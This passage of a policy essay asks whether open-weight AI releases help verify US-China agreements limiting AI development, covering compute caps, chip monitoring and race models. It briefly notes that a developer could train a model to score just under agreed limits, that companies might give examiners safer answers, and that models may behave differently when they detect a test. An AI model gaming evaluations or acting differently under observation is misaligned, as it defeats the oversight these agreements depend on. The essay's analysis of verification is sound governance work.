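He was right about the Americans. His reasoning worked because physicists normally publish a great deal. If he put the chance of seeing fission papers at 95 percent in peacetime and only 10 percent under secrecy, their absence was 18 times as likely under secrecy. Starting from even odds, he could be about 95 percent confident that someone was holding the papers back.

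Flerov could infer less about the bomb itself from the missing papers. American physicists and journal editors began withholding papers on fission in 1940, more than a year before Roosevelt approved a full effort to build a weapon. Had Flerov visited the library in early 1941, he might have seen the same gap and assumed the project was further along than it was. Soviet spies had also been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, so Flerov's letter was not Moscow's only source of information.

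Foreign analysts could draw a similar inference about AI. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all stopped publishing weights in the same month, analysts would have good reason to suspect that something had changed. But hiding a single model would leave no such gap. And once a licensing rule is in force, analysts already know that the government may be withholding models, so they can learn little from a gap about whether those models break a promise.

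### How a release can mislead

A country that publishes models can still give a false impression. A developer may release a version that lacks some of the original model's abilities, and tests of that version would then understate what the developer can build.

A change in the delay between finishing and publishing models can distort the apparent pace of progress. A constant delay does little harm, because analysts who know its length can allow for it. Suppose a country's AI improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and over one year its companies gradually go from publishing models two months after finishing them to publishing after eight. The public models would gain only 7 points that year. A rival could easily think the country had halved its pace, perhaps to keep a promise, when its laboratories had not slowed.

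A deadline can have the reverse effect. If companies rushed to publish before the final catalogue and cut their delay from four months to one over three months, they would show six months of progress in that time, and the country would seem to have doubled its pace.

A show of strength can also make a country look stronger than it is. In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new M-4 long-range bombers over a Moscow air show that foreign attachés attended. By the usual account, ten aircraft flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so spectators thought they had seen 28. American intelligence later forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by about 1960. The Soviet Union never came close to that number, and photographs from American U-2 spy planes helped correct the forecast.

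AI companies can put on similar displays when they control what the audience sees, as Alibaba did with its early claims for the Qwen 3.8 Max preview. Publishing the weights makes such claims much harder to sustain because outsiders can then examine the model, which the attachés could not do with the bombers.

The Americans overestimated how many bombers the Soviets had, though they were right that the aircraft could fly. Released weights can mislead in the same way, because a country can put much of its computing power into one impressive model without being able to train several more or run it for millions of users. A rival could correctly measure the model's capability and still greatly overestimate the industry behind it.

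### A rule against hiding the evidence

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in their missile treaties. During test flights, missiles radioed measurements called telemetry to their engineers, and each side intercepted the other's signals to learn about its missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited the improvements each country could make to its missiles, and telemetry helped each side check the other's compliance. An understanding attached to the treaty allowed either side to encrypt its telemetry, except where doing so impeded verification.

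That exception was hard to apply. The country testing a missile decided which signals to encrypt, and the Americans were reluctant to say exactly which ones they needed, since that would have revealed what they could intercept. The Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments said they would respect its limits, but the Reagan administration later accused Moscow of breaking the telemetry rule, and Moscow denied it. The much stricter START treaty of 1991 banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over recordings of its flight tests.

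An AI agreement could include a comparable promise that neither government would use its publication rules to hide results the other needed to check a limit. China's Commerce Ministry, for example, might report each licence it refused and the model's scores on agreed tests, without handing over the weights. If the ministry blocked nine in ten forbidden models and the rival expected to hear about half of those, a forbidden model would have a 55 percent chance of coming to light. Silence would then raise the rival's confidence that no forbidden model existed from 50 to 69 percent. Without the reports, it would rise only to 53 percent.

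Radars and satellites let each side detect the other's missile launches even when it could not read the telemetry, so it knew that a test had taken place and produced data. But a company can train a forbidden AI model without producing any comparable signal. China's draft also regulates only transfers abroad, so a company that built such a model for use at home would never apply for a licence, and the ministry would have no refusal to report.

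## Which promises of restraint a public release can confirm or refute

The argument's third premise is that a government can check a rival's promises if it knows how advanced the rival's AI is. Whether it can depends on the promise. A published model can prove that a country has broken a limit on what it builds, but not that the country has kept one. Rules about the published models themselves are much easier to check.

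The table covers the four kinds of restraint commitment, plus a safety standard that applies only to published models.

| Commitment | A release exposes a breach if | A release can confirm | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The model is too large for anyone to have trained it properly within the cap | That this model probably stayed under a cap far above its estimated compute | Token counts, failed runs and every other model |
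| Capability ceiling | The model scores above the ceiling on the agreed tests | That this model is below the ceiling on those tests | Every internal model |
| Pause | The developer must have trained the model after the pause began | Almost nothing | Training that never leads to a release |
| Publication ban | The model is one the ban covers | That this model is one the rules allow | Private transfers of weights, and all internal models |
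| Safety standard for published models | The model fails the agreed tests | That the model passes them | What the developer did before release, and what others do with the model later |

### Catching a breach

A public release can expose a breach of a capability ceiling more clearly than a breach of any other limit on development. If a company publishes a model above the ceiling, any laboratory with enough chips can run the agreed tests and confirm the breach. The company can't withdraw the evidence, because other people have copies of the model.

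Even a clear breach of a limit on what models can do might be an accident, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that limits training compute, although the team would have preferred to limit abilities directly. The treaty is meant to stop anyone building AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

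A treaty would also have to say whether its limit applies to the model as published or to the model after others have improved it. If it covers later improvements, companies would need to keep their published models below the limit, and nobody knows how far below is enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that no one has yet defined capability levels in a way that developers can't get around. For example, a developer could train its model to score just under the limit on the agreed tests.

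A public release is more likely to reveal a breach of a low compute cap than of a high one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would reach that limit after about 1.6 trillion training tokens, a tenth of what Moonshot used for the smaller K2. A developer would have little reason to train so large a model on so few tokens, so a new public model of K3's size would be strong evidence of a breach.

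The developer could reply that it had trained the model before the agreement began. Weights don't reliably show when a model was trained, which also makes a pause hard to check. An evaluator could disconnect the model from the internet and ask it about recent events. If it knew the result of an election held after the pause began, somebody must have trained it on later text. But a small amount of further training could add that knowledge to an older model, and the draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement.

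To help check later releases against a pause, each developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of every model it had on the day the pause began. It would then have to explain any release that matched none of these fingerprints. Even light further training changes the fingerprint, so a developer that claimed a release was a modified old model would have to produce the original for comparison.

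### Rules about the published models themselves

The best argument for open weights as a basis for agreement concerns rules of this kind. Loke and Casper made it in The Wire China in June 2026, soon after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. American media had reported that the summit's AI topics would include the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors.

Loke and Casper argue that both governments have reason to cooperate, because a disaster caused by an open model would probably bring a public backlash in either country. Both have also begun looking for dangers. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A leading think tank with ties to the Chinese government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has been testing open models.

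Anyone can check a public model without trusting its developer. Suppose China and the United States agree that no company will publish a model that gives untrained people serious help in making a pathogen, even after a fixed amount of further training. Laboratories in both countries could download a new model, give it that training, run the agreed tests and compare results without needing each other's permission. The same approach works for a rule that a model's safeguards must survive a set amount of tampering, or that companies may not publish the weights of models that score above a certain level.

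Downloading a model also avoids some weaknesses of testing it through its developer's website. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by RAND Corporation researchers, points out that a dishonest company might recognise an examiner's internet address and give that examiner safer answers. The company can't do this to someone running the weights on their own machines, although a model might still behave differently when a question looks like a test. The study also notes that public testing misses AI that its owner never offers to the public, such as a system used for a large disinformation operation or for launching cyberattacks. Releasing the weights of other models doesn't reveal these systems.

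Some rules about published models concern the developer's conduct, and the weights are poor evidence of it. If a standard requires companies to test models for a month before release, the weights of a safe model would not show whether its developer ran the tests.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can test the weights only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. A breach of a publication ban is easy to see, and detecting it can deter the next breach, but the first can't be undone. To prevent the harm, an evaluator would have to test the model while it was still internal, which would require the trust or special access that Loke and Casper hope to avoid. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June set up pre-release tests for high-risk American models, but companies take part voluntarily.

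A promise not to build something applies to every data centre in the country, and a downloaded file provides very little evidence about them. Loke and Casper don't claim that open weights would verify a national limit on development, and they don't explain how anyone would check the red lines they hope to see later for closed models.

### Restraint leaves fewer models to test

A government worried enough about powerful models to limit their development would probably not want the public to be able to download them. The better an agreement worked, the fewer advanced models would be available for outsiders to test.

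The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would largely end the publication of frontier weights without banning it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the agreement, companies could still publish smaller new models and lightly modified old ones. According to the draft's notes, nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Outsiders would therefore have plenty of models to download, but few new ones from which they could learn much about the frontier.

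They would also learn less about how companies built those models. Article VIII forbids states from publishing prohibited research, which could include methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Developers now describe many such methods in the technical reports that accompany their weights.

Confidential testing would replace some of this evidence. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it, and a joint technical body could demand copies of the model, including the final version. Article XIII lets the body test these models and give governments a summary of the results. A government could examine a model trained in another country only if the owner agreed. Washington and Beijing would also receive the body's declarations, monitoring data and inspection reports. They would therefore know more about each other's declared models than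 they do now, though everyone else would probably know less.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Any cap near or below the compute of today's best models would have a similar effect on releases.

An agreement would also make the absence of a release weaker evidence of restraint. That absence is informative today because companies are under commercial pressure to publish their models. Under an agreement, publishing a model that broke a ceiling or cap would reveal the violation, so the same pressure would push companies to withhold it, and years without a forbidden release would do little to reassure a rival.

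Narrower agreements interfere less with open releases. A ceiling on hacking ability would still let companies publish models that excel at mathematics or translation. The standards Loke and Casper propose would interfere even less, because they are meant to keep open models available.

The two proposals could also be adopted in sequence. Scher and colleagues list working with China on standards for open weights, particularly concerning biological and other weapons of mass destruction, as one step governments could take today. Later in their sequence, the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before major training runs. Public weights would be most useful in the early stages, before either country had accepted a limit on development.

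### Who is to blame for a forbidden release

If a Chinese start-up published a model above an agreed ceiling, Washington could prove the breach within days. It would still have to work out whether Beijing had approved the release, ignored it or known nothing about it, because the weights would be the same in each case.

The company that built a model might not be the one that published it. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. A foreign group could also take a Chinese model that complied with the ceiling, train it further and publish a version that didn't. Evaluators could often identify the original model by comparing weights, but that wouldn't tell them who did the later training or whether Beijing should have prevented it.

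Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each state promises not to run forbidden training and not to let anyone in its territory do so. It is therefore legally responsible whether it breaks the rule itself or fails to stop someone else, but the sensible response differs. A government that has lost control of a company may need help and time to tighten its rules, while one that is cheating may respond only to pressure. Confusing the two could be dangerous, because the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

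Baker and colleagues suggest judging a government by whether it reports violations on its territory, which it should usually discover before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the company, the company is probably to blame, but if it says nothing, the government may be complicit.

A government's willingness to report its own companies' releases is a weaker test of restraint when the releases are public, because everybody sees the model at the same time. Beijing would gain little credit for reporting a model that American laboratories had already downloaded. The test would work better if companies had to notify their government before publishing. Officials who received a notice and let the release go ahead could no longer claim to be surprised, and a company that sent no notice would have broken its own country's law.

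China's proposed licensing rules could create a record of official review, but the promised automatic licences for open-source releases would weaken it. An automatic licence would show that the company had filed the paperwork, but an official might not have read it.

Under the draft, the accused government would also have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues list further steps, starting with a focused investigation, followed by more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of particular computing clusters and partial penalties. A government that hands over the company's training records early would be more believable than one that waits for the complaint to escalate.

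### What verification researchers would check instead

Researchers who study these agreements mostly want to monitor chips, because frontier training still needs thousands of them for months. Baker and colleagues adapted their approach from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Companies and cloud providers would confidentially declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then try to answer four questions:

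- Did the chips really do the declared work?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do other work?
- Does the country have large clusters that it hasn't declared?

The study describes six largely separate ways of answering them, and each could in principle answer all four.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | A state might defeat the features, and owners might have to replace older chips |
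| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers have yet to build and test suitable devices |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors repeat samples of declared work and check that it accounts for the chips' total activity | The method has unsolved technical problems and probably needs a separate computing cluster that both sides trust |
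| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers improve them. According to Scher and colleagues, leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think only hundreds are essential to frontier development. A secret project would need some of these people, so the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak.

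Inspectors could also start counting chips now. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread training over several sites. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none had left. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to join a large training run.

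Small sites would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues say that a centre equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Yet their draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 chips, because 16 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

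The draft has a serious weakness in that the United States or China could block a surprise inspection on its own territory. Every inspection needs the agreement of all members of an executive council, and at first those two countries would be the only members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, avoids the problem by letting a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

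Work from 2026 fills in technical details but leaves much unsettled:

- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the methods of nuclear inspectors, who track declared material, visit sites and study satellite images, and warns that each comparison with AI has significant limits.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a cluster has computed, but leaves to others the question of whether the work was allowed.
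- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses technical feasibility only, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such studies could help people who want to evade the checks.

None of the six methods relies on public models, and Baker and colleagues treat open-source information as a less reliable supplement, alongside satellite images. Scher and Thiergart discuss how governments could test each other's models. The main difficulties are making sure that the examiner has the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe and designing tests that work. Published weights remove much of the concern about secrecy, since the developer has already released the model, but they don't show that it is the model the examiner needs to test.

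### What published models could add

Open-weight models already help in deciding where to set a limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They had good estimates for only some models because many companies publish too little. Open-weight releases often include the figures needed for such estimates.

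Governments would have to keep updating the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just over two years a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. New public models could show whether the estimate still held. If companies stopped publishing, the joint technical body would have to rely on models developers submitted to it.

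Releases could also help expose cheating. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so the weakest check largely determines how well the whole system works. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, and there is an independent 10 percent chance that the forbidden model will become public, the chance of exposure rises to 37 percent. This improvement is modest, but it requires almost no effort from the other side.

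A release that refutes a promise of restraint would most likely come from an insider. A leaked model that solves problems beyond any known system proves that somebody built it, whereas a leaked document can be forged. Publishing the weights would also spread the dangerous model, so a whistleblower should give them to inspectors instead, which the draft's confidential reporting channels would allow. Inspectors would still have to confirm which country the model came from.

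A public model can cast doubt on a country's declaration. Suppose a country declares that its largest training run this year used 8 × 10^23 FLOP. One of its companies then publishes a model that performs as well as one trained a year earlier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, the company should have needed about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the declared maximum. The company may have hidden some compute or found a much more efficient method, and either could be a breach if the agreement also restricts research into such methods. But it might instead have trained its model on a foreign model's answers, so the discrepancy would justify an inspection without proving a breach.

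A model that appears on no register would be an easier case. If its size implied that training had used more compute than the reporting threshold, the country would have to explain why nobody had declared the run.

### Why the size of the gap affects the terms

Governments also need an estimate of the gap between their AI capabilities before they can agree on terms. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months and argues that each country's incentives to join an agreement may depend heavily on the size of that lead. Tests of public models are the main open evidence of the gap, and published estimates range from about two to nine months.

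A ceiling set at the level of today's best American model would stop American companies at once but leave Chinese companies room to catch up. The United States would give up much more if China were nine months behind than if it were two, and with the larger gap Washington might demand a lower ceiling or something else in return. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give away the American lead, and they estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A smaller gap would shorten that pause and make a joint agreement more valuable to a cautious American government.

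Finke mainly asks when states should relax a limit. He thinks that if the leading country cares most about reducing risk, a larger gap makes it easier to choose conditions that track the real risk, even when they are harder to verify. When the gap is small, the parties may prefer simpler conditions, such as a fixed date, because nobody can dispute whether they have been met.

The gap also matters when a country wants to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give members time to stay ahead of an outside country that suddenly gains the means to catch up. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months and would make the departing country remove its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. If a country gave four months' notice and one of its companies published a far stronger model a week after the exit, other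 governments would suspect, with good reason, that the company had trained it while the agreement still applied, since frontier training usually takes months. But the agreement would no longer bind the country, even if it had broken the agreement.

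## Whether seeing a rival's capability encourages restraint or racing

The fourth premise is that governments are more willing to hold back when they can check on each other. Formal models of technology races suggest that this depends on how large a capability gap the checking reveals. Publishing weights lets a rival use the model as well as learn what it can do.

### A race in which caution costs speed

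*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

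A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, and how much that point matters depends on µ, the top of the capability range. The point is worth half the range if capabilities run from 0 to 2 and all of it if they run from 0 to 1. In the second case, a reckless team with almost no capability could draw level with the strongest one.

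Suppose two countries can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because its AI will probably fail if s − Δ is small. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore accept second place if:

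s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can be as careful as Δ/e allows, where Δ is its lead over the laggard. If it is more careful than that, the laggard will take the risk and overtake it. The leader's caution therefore depends on the size of its lead, regardless of its absolute capability.

When each country knows only its own capability, c, it settles on a safety level of c/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A strong country can take more precautions because it expects to win anyway, while a weak one takes more risk because it can win only if its rival is weak too.

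### Two countries, with and without secrecy

In an example with two countries at maximum enmity (e = 1), where capabilities can be anything from 0 to 2, the leader has 1.5 and the laggard 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, wins, and runs a 25 percent risk of disaster. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, the size of its lead, and the risk rises to 90 percent.

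Now suppose the laggard has a capability of only 0.3. Under secrecy, the leader still runs a 25 percent risk. If the countries can see each other's capability, the leader knows it is 1.2 ahead and takes every precaution, so the risk falls to zero.

Whether openness is safer overall depends on how often the countries turn out to be close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average risks of disaster for two countries:

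| Enmity (e) | Capability ranges from 0 to | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, because a country that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind gains little by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. This no longer describes the leading developers, which test their own models constantly.

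The practical choice is between the last two columns. Openness is riskier when capability matters most, because the two countries are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. Openness is safer in the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives a large advantage. In that case, a lead of half a point is enough for complete safety if both countries can see it, while a country that sees only its own capability always takes some risk.

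Armstrong and colleagues describe the danger as "the curse of too much information". They would encourage sharing information where enmity and capability are low, and secrecy where either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### What changes when luck plays a part

In that race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. If one country's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is:

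P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function and m, called decisiveness, is how reliably a better score leads to victory. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. In the original race, m is infinite.

Adding luck to the model can reverse the conclusion about openness. In the plotted example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when m, which is lower when luck matters more, is below 6, and riskier when m is above 6. When luck matters a lot, a close rival gains little by cutting corners, and two countries that can see each other's capabilities become more careful quickly. Under secrecy, weak countries keep taking risks because they don't know how far behind they are.

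Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. By that test, decisiveness in AI now looks fairly high, because developers keep improving the same basic design and progress has been regular enough for Epoch AI to fit a straight line to it. This would put AI among the races in which seeing a close rival is dangerous.

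But it is unclear what winning the race would mean. Chan (2026) observes in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that customers are moving to Chinese models that offer about 90 percent of an American model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A country can therefore be months behind and still gain users. If the race has no finishing line, or nobody knows where it is, a small lead may matter very little.

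The runner-up is also unlikely to stop developing the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to races in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, and find that the risk rises whether or not the countries can see each other's capabilities. Each country then gains less from its own caution, so it is less cautious.

### Sputnik and the missiles that didn't exist

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Soviet-American races of the 1950s. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, its lead was narrow and visible to everyone, and this set off a race. President Eisenhower, who had given the American programme a low priority, made it urgent, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later.

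Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the missile race. By 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. Instead of giving up, the United States built as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if Moscow had credibly shown how many missiles it had.

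A few historical cases chosen to fit a theory cannot test it. The missile case also shows that published models can offer only limited reassurance, because they don't reveal what a country is withholding. If the Soviet Union had put its four missiles on display, the Americans would have wondered how many more it was hiding. They lowered their estimate largely because satellites photographed the places where more missiles would have been.

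Neither race model includes an agreement. Each country can choose only its own level of caution, so the results describe the effect of visibility before countries have made any promises. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information works differently when agreements are possible, because each state can then make its restraint depend on the other's. This possibility is more hopeful for the fourth premise.

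### Why a country may refuse to be checked

If agreements can turn information into restraint, it is puzzling that countries make so few of them. Building weapons is expensive, so both sides would usually be better off agreeing on the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a country can allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the inspections themselves are the obstacle.

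One requirement for an agreement is transparency, meaning that the other side must be likely enough to catch a cheat. Suppose a secret weapons effort has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitors have a 30 percent chance of detecting it if it hasn't yet succeeded. The chance that the effort comes to light, through success or detection, is 33.5 percent (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95). Leaving aside the cost of the weapons, the agreement then holds if success would gain the cheat no more than 6.7 times what the agreement can offer it (33.5 / 5). If the effort has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the same monitoring deters it only if the gain is at most 1.3 times what the agreement can offer. Technologies that a country can develop quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

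The second requirement is security. Inspectors who search a military base for forbidden missiles will also learn how to attack it. If monitoring gives the inspecting side too great a military advantage, that side may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is close enough to catch cheating and limited enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful for war, a deal would always be available.

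They found this conflict in several attempts at arms control. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s, even though it had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying, but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections.

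*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to the monitoring of AI chips. Records of a data centre's chip use could show that a country had kept to a compute cap, but they could also reveal how quickly it can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and which sites do secret work. A country that fears this will offer less information, and its rival will then ask for more access to make up for the uncertainty. Better analysis could make this worse, because the same tools that find a hidden training run can extract secrets from innocuous records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about small satellites and AI in arms control generally.

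### Whether published weights avoid the problem

Published weights seem to avoid the conflict between transparency and security. An American laboratory can test Kimi K3 without sending inspectors into Chinese facilities or learning anything Moonshot was still trying to hide.

Open-weight releases are especially useful evidence when a country's political system is closed. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less burdensome for a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities than for one whose government conceals a good deal and whose military runs the relevant sites. The Chinese government would worry more about foreign inspectors than it does about foreigners downloading Chinese models.

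But developers choose which models to release, which makes the weights safe to share but weak evidence of restraint. Other countries could see the warships that the treaty limited, whereas outsiders see only the models a developer has chosen to show. The trade-off returns when a government tries to check for a more capable internal model, because it would need access to computing records, staff or unreleased weights, which contain the secrets a rival would want.

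Published weights carry some security risk. If an army adapts a public model for its own use, an enemy can study the original to find inputs that make it fail, and some of those inputs will probably work on the army's version too. The army can avoid this by using an unpublished model.

Moonshot and Alibaba can currently decide for each model whether the publicity from releasing it is worth the loss of secrecy. If another country came to depend on these releases for reassurance, keeping one model closed could look like cheating. The developer would then have to choose between alarming a foreign government and giving up a commercial secret.

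### Informing a rival and equipping it

A release tells a rival how capable a model is, and it also gives the rival a working copy. The race models deal only with the first effect. They ask what happens when a country learns its opponent's capability, while its own stays the same. Other arrangements separate the two effects:

| What happens | What the rival learns | What the rival can use |
|---|---|---|
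| A company publishes the weights | The model's abilities, including those that more training brings out | A permanent copy that it can adapt |
| A company sells access as a service | Most abilities, apart from those the service blocks | The service, for as long as the company allows it, and the model's answers |
| A trusted body tests the model and reports the scores | The scores | Nothing |
| A spy steals an internal model | The model's abilities, without the owner knowing | A working copy |

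The third arrangement would provide most of the reassurance without giving anyone the model's capabilities. If its rival trusts the testers, a government that wants only to prove its restraint therefore does not need to publish weights.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that openness, by which he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing research promptly, could make the last stage of the AI race more closely competitive. If every developer has the same methods, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, and more groups can work close to the frontier. The leader then can't pause to make its system safe, or accept safety measures that make it slower or weaker, without giving up its lead. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

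Bostrom also saw a benefit in a close race, which makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good on balance, but was less sure of openness about capability.

Publishing weights goes further than the openness he mainly discussed, because it shares the trained model as well as the method. A country with few chips can download a model it could not have trained. It still can't train the next one without more chips, so the race tightens more among those who adapt existing models than among those who build new ones.

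China's open models trail the best American ones, so they give Washington information but comparatively little capability it didn't already have. They help countries and companies further behind much more. If an American company published its strongest model, China would receive a better model than any it is known to have. The leader therefore gives up more by publishing than a follower does, which may be one reason the best American models are closed. But a follower can also discover useful methods. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model described a way of training models to reason that OpenAI had kept to itself, and American researchers were soon copying it.

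Later models of technology races disagree about whether a laggard that catches up makes everyone less safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up would increase the danger. In an earlier model that Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a wide gap between rivals reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high, because a very hostile rival that is far behind has more reason to take risks.

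Sharing technology might also encourage restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the nuclear agency, describes a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain works because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks its promise. Once a country's AI companies have published their models' weights, its government can't withdraw them, so it has less to offer in such a bargain.

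### How much room a lead provides

Some supporters of slowing down argue that a country can do it safely only from a position of strength. Bostrom's example is a system that needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. A developer nine months ahead of its rivals could do the work and still be first, while a developer with a two-month lead would be overtaken. Published estimates of America's lead over China range from two to nine months, so the example could support opposite policies depending on which estimate is right.

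In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for export controls on chips to preserve a lead that democracies could partly "spend" on learning to understand their models before building more powerful ones.

In September 2026 he published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating globally. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, but the other two steps require competitors to move as well, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument when the race is close.

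The opposing view is that a visibly shrinking lead leaves no such room. A government that sees its rival catching up will want its own companies to go faster and will be suspicious of anyone who suggests a pause. The formula for two countries that can see each other's capability implies the same. It sets the leader's safety level at Δ/e, so halving the lead, Δ, also halves the leader's caution, unless the leader was already far enough ahead to be completely safe.

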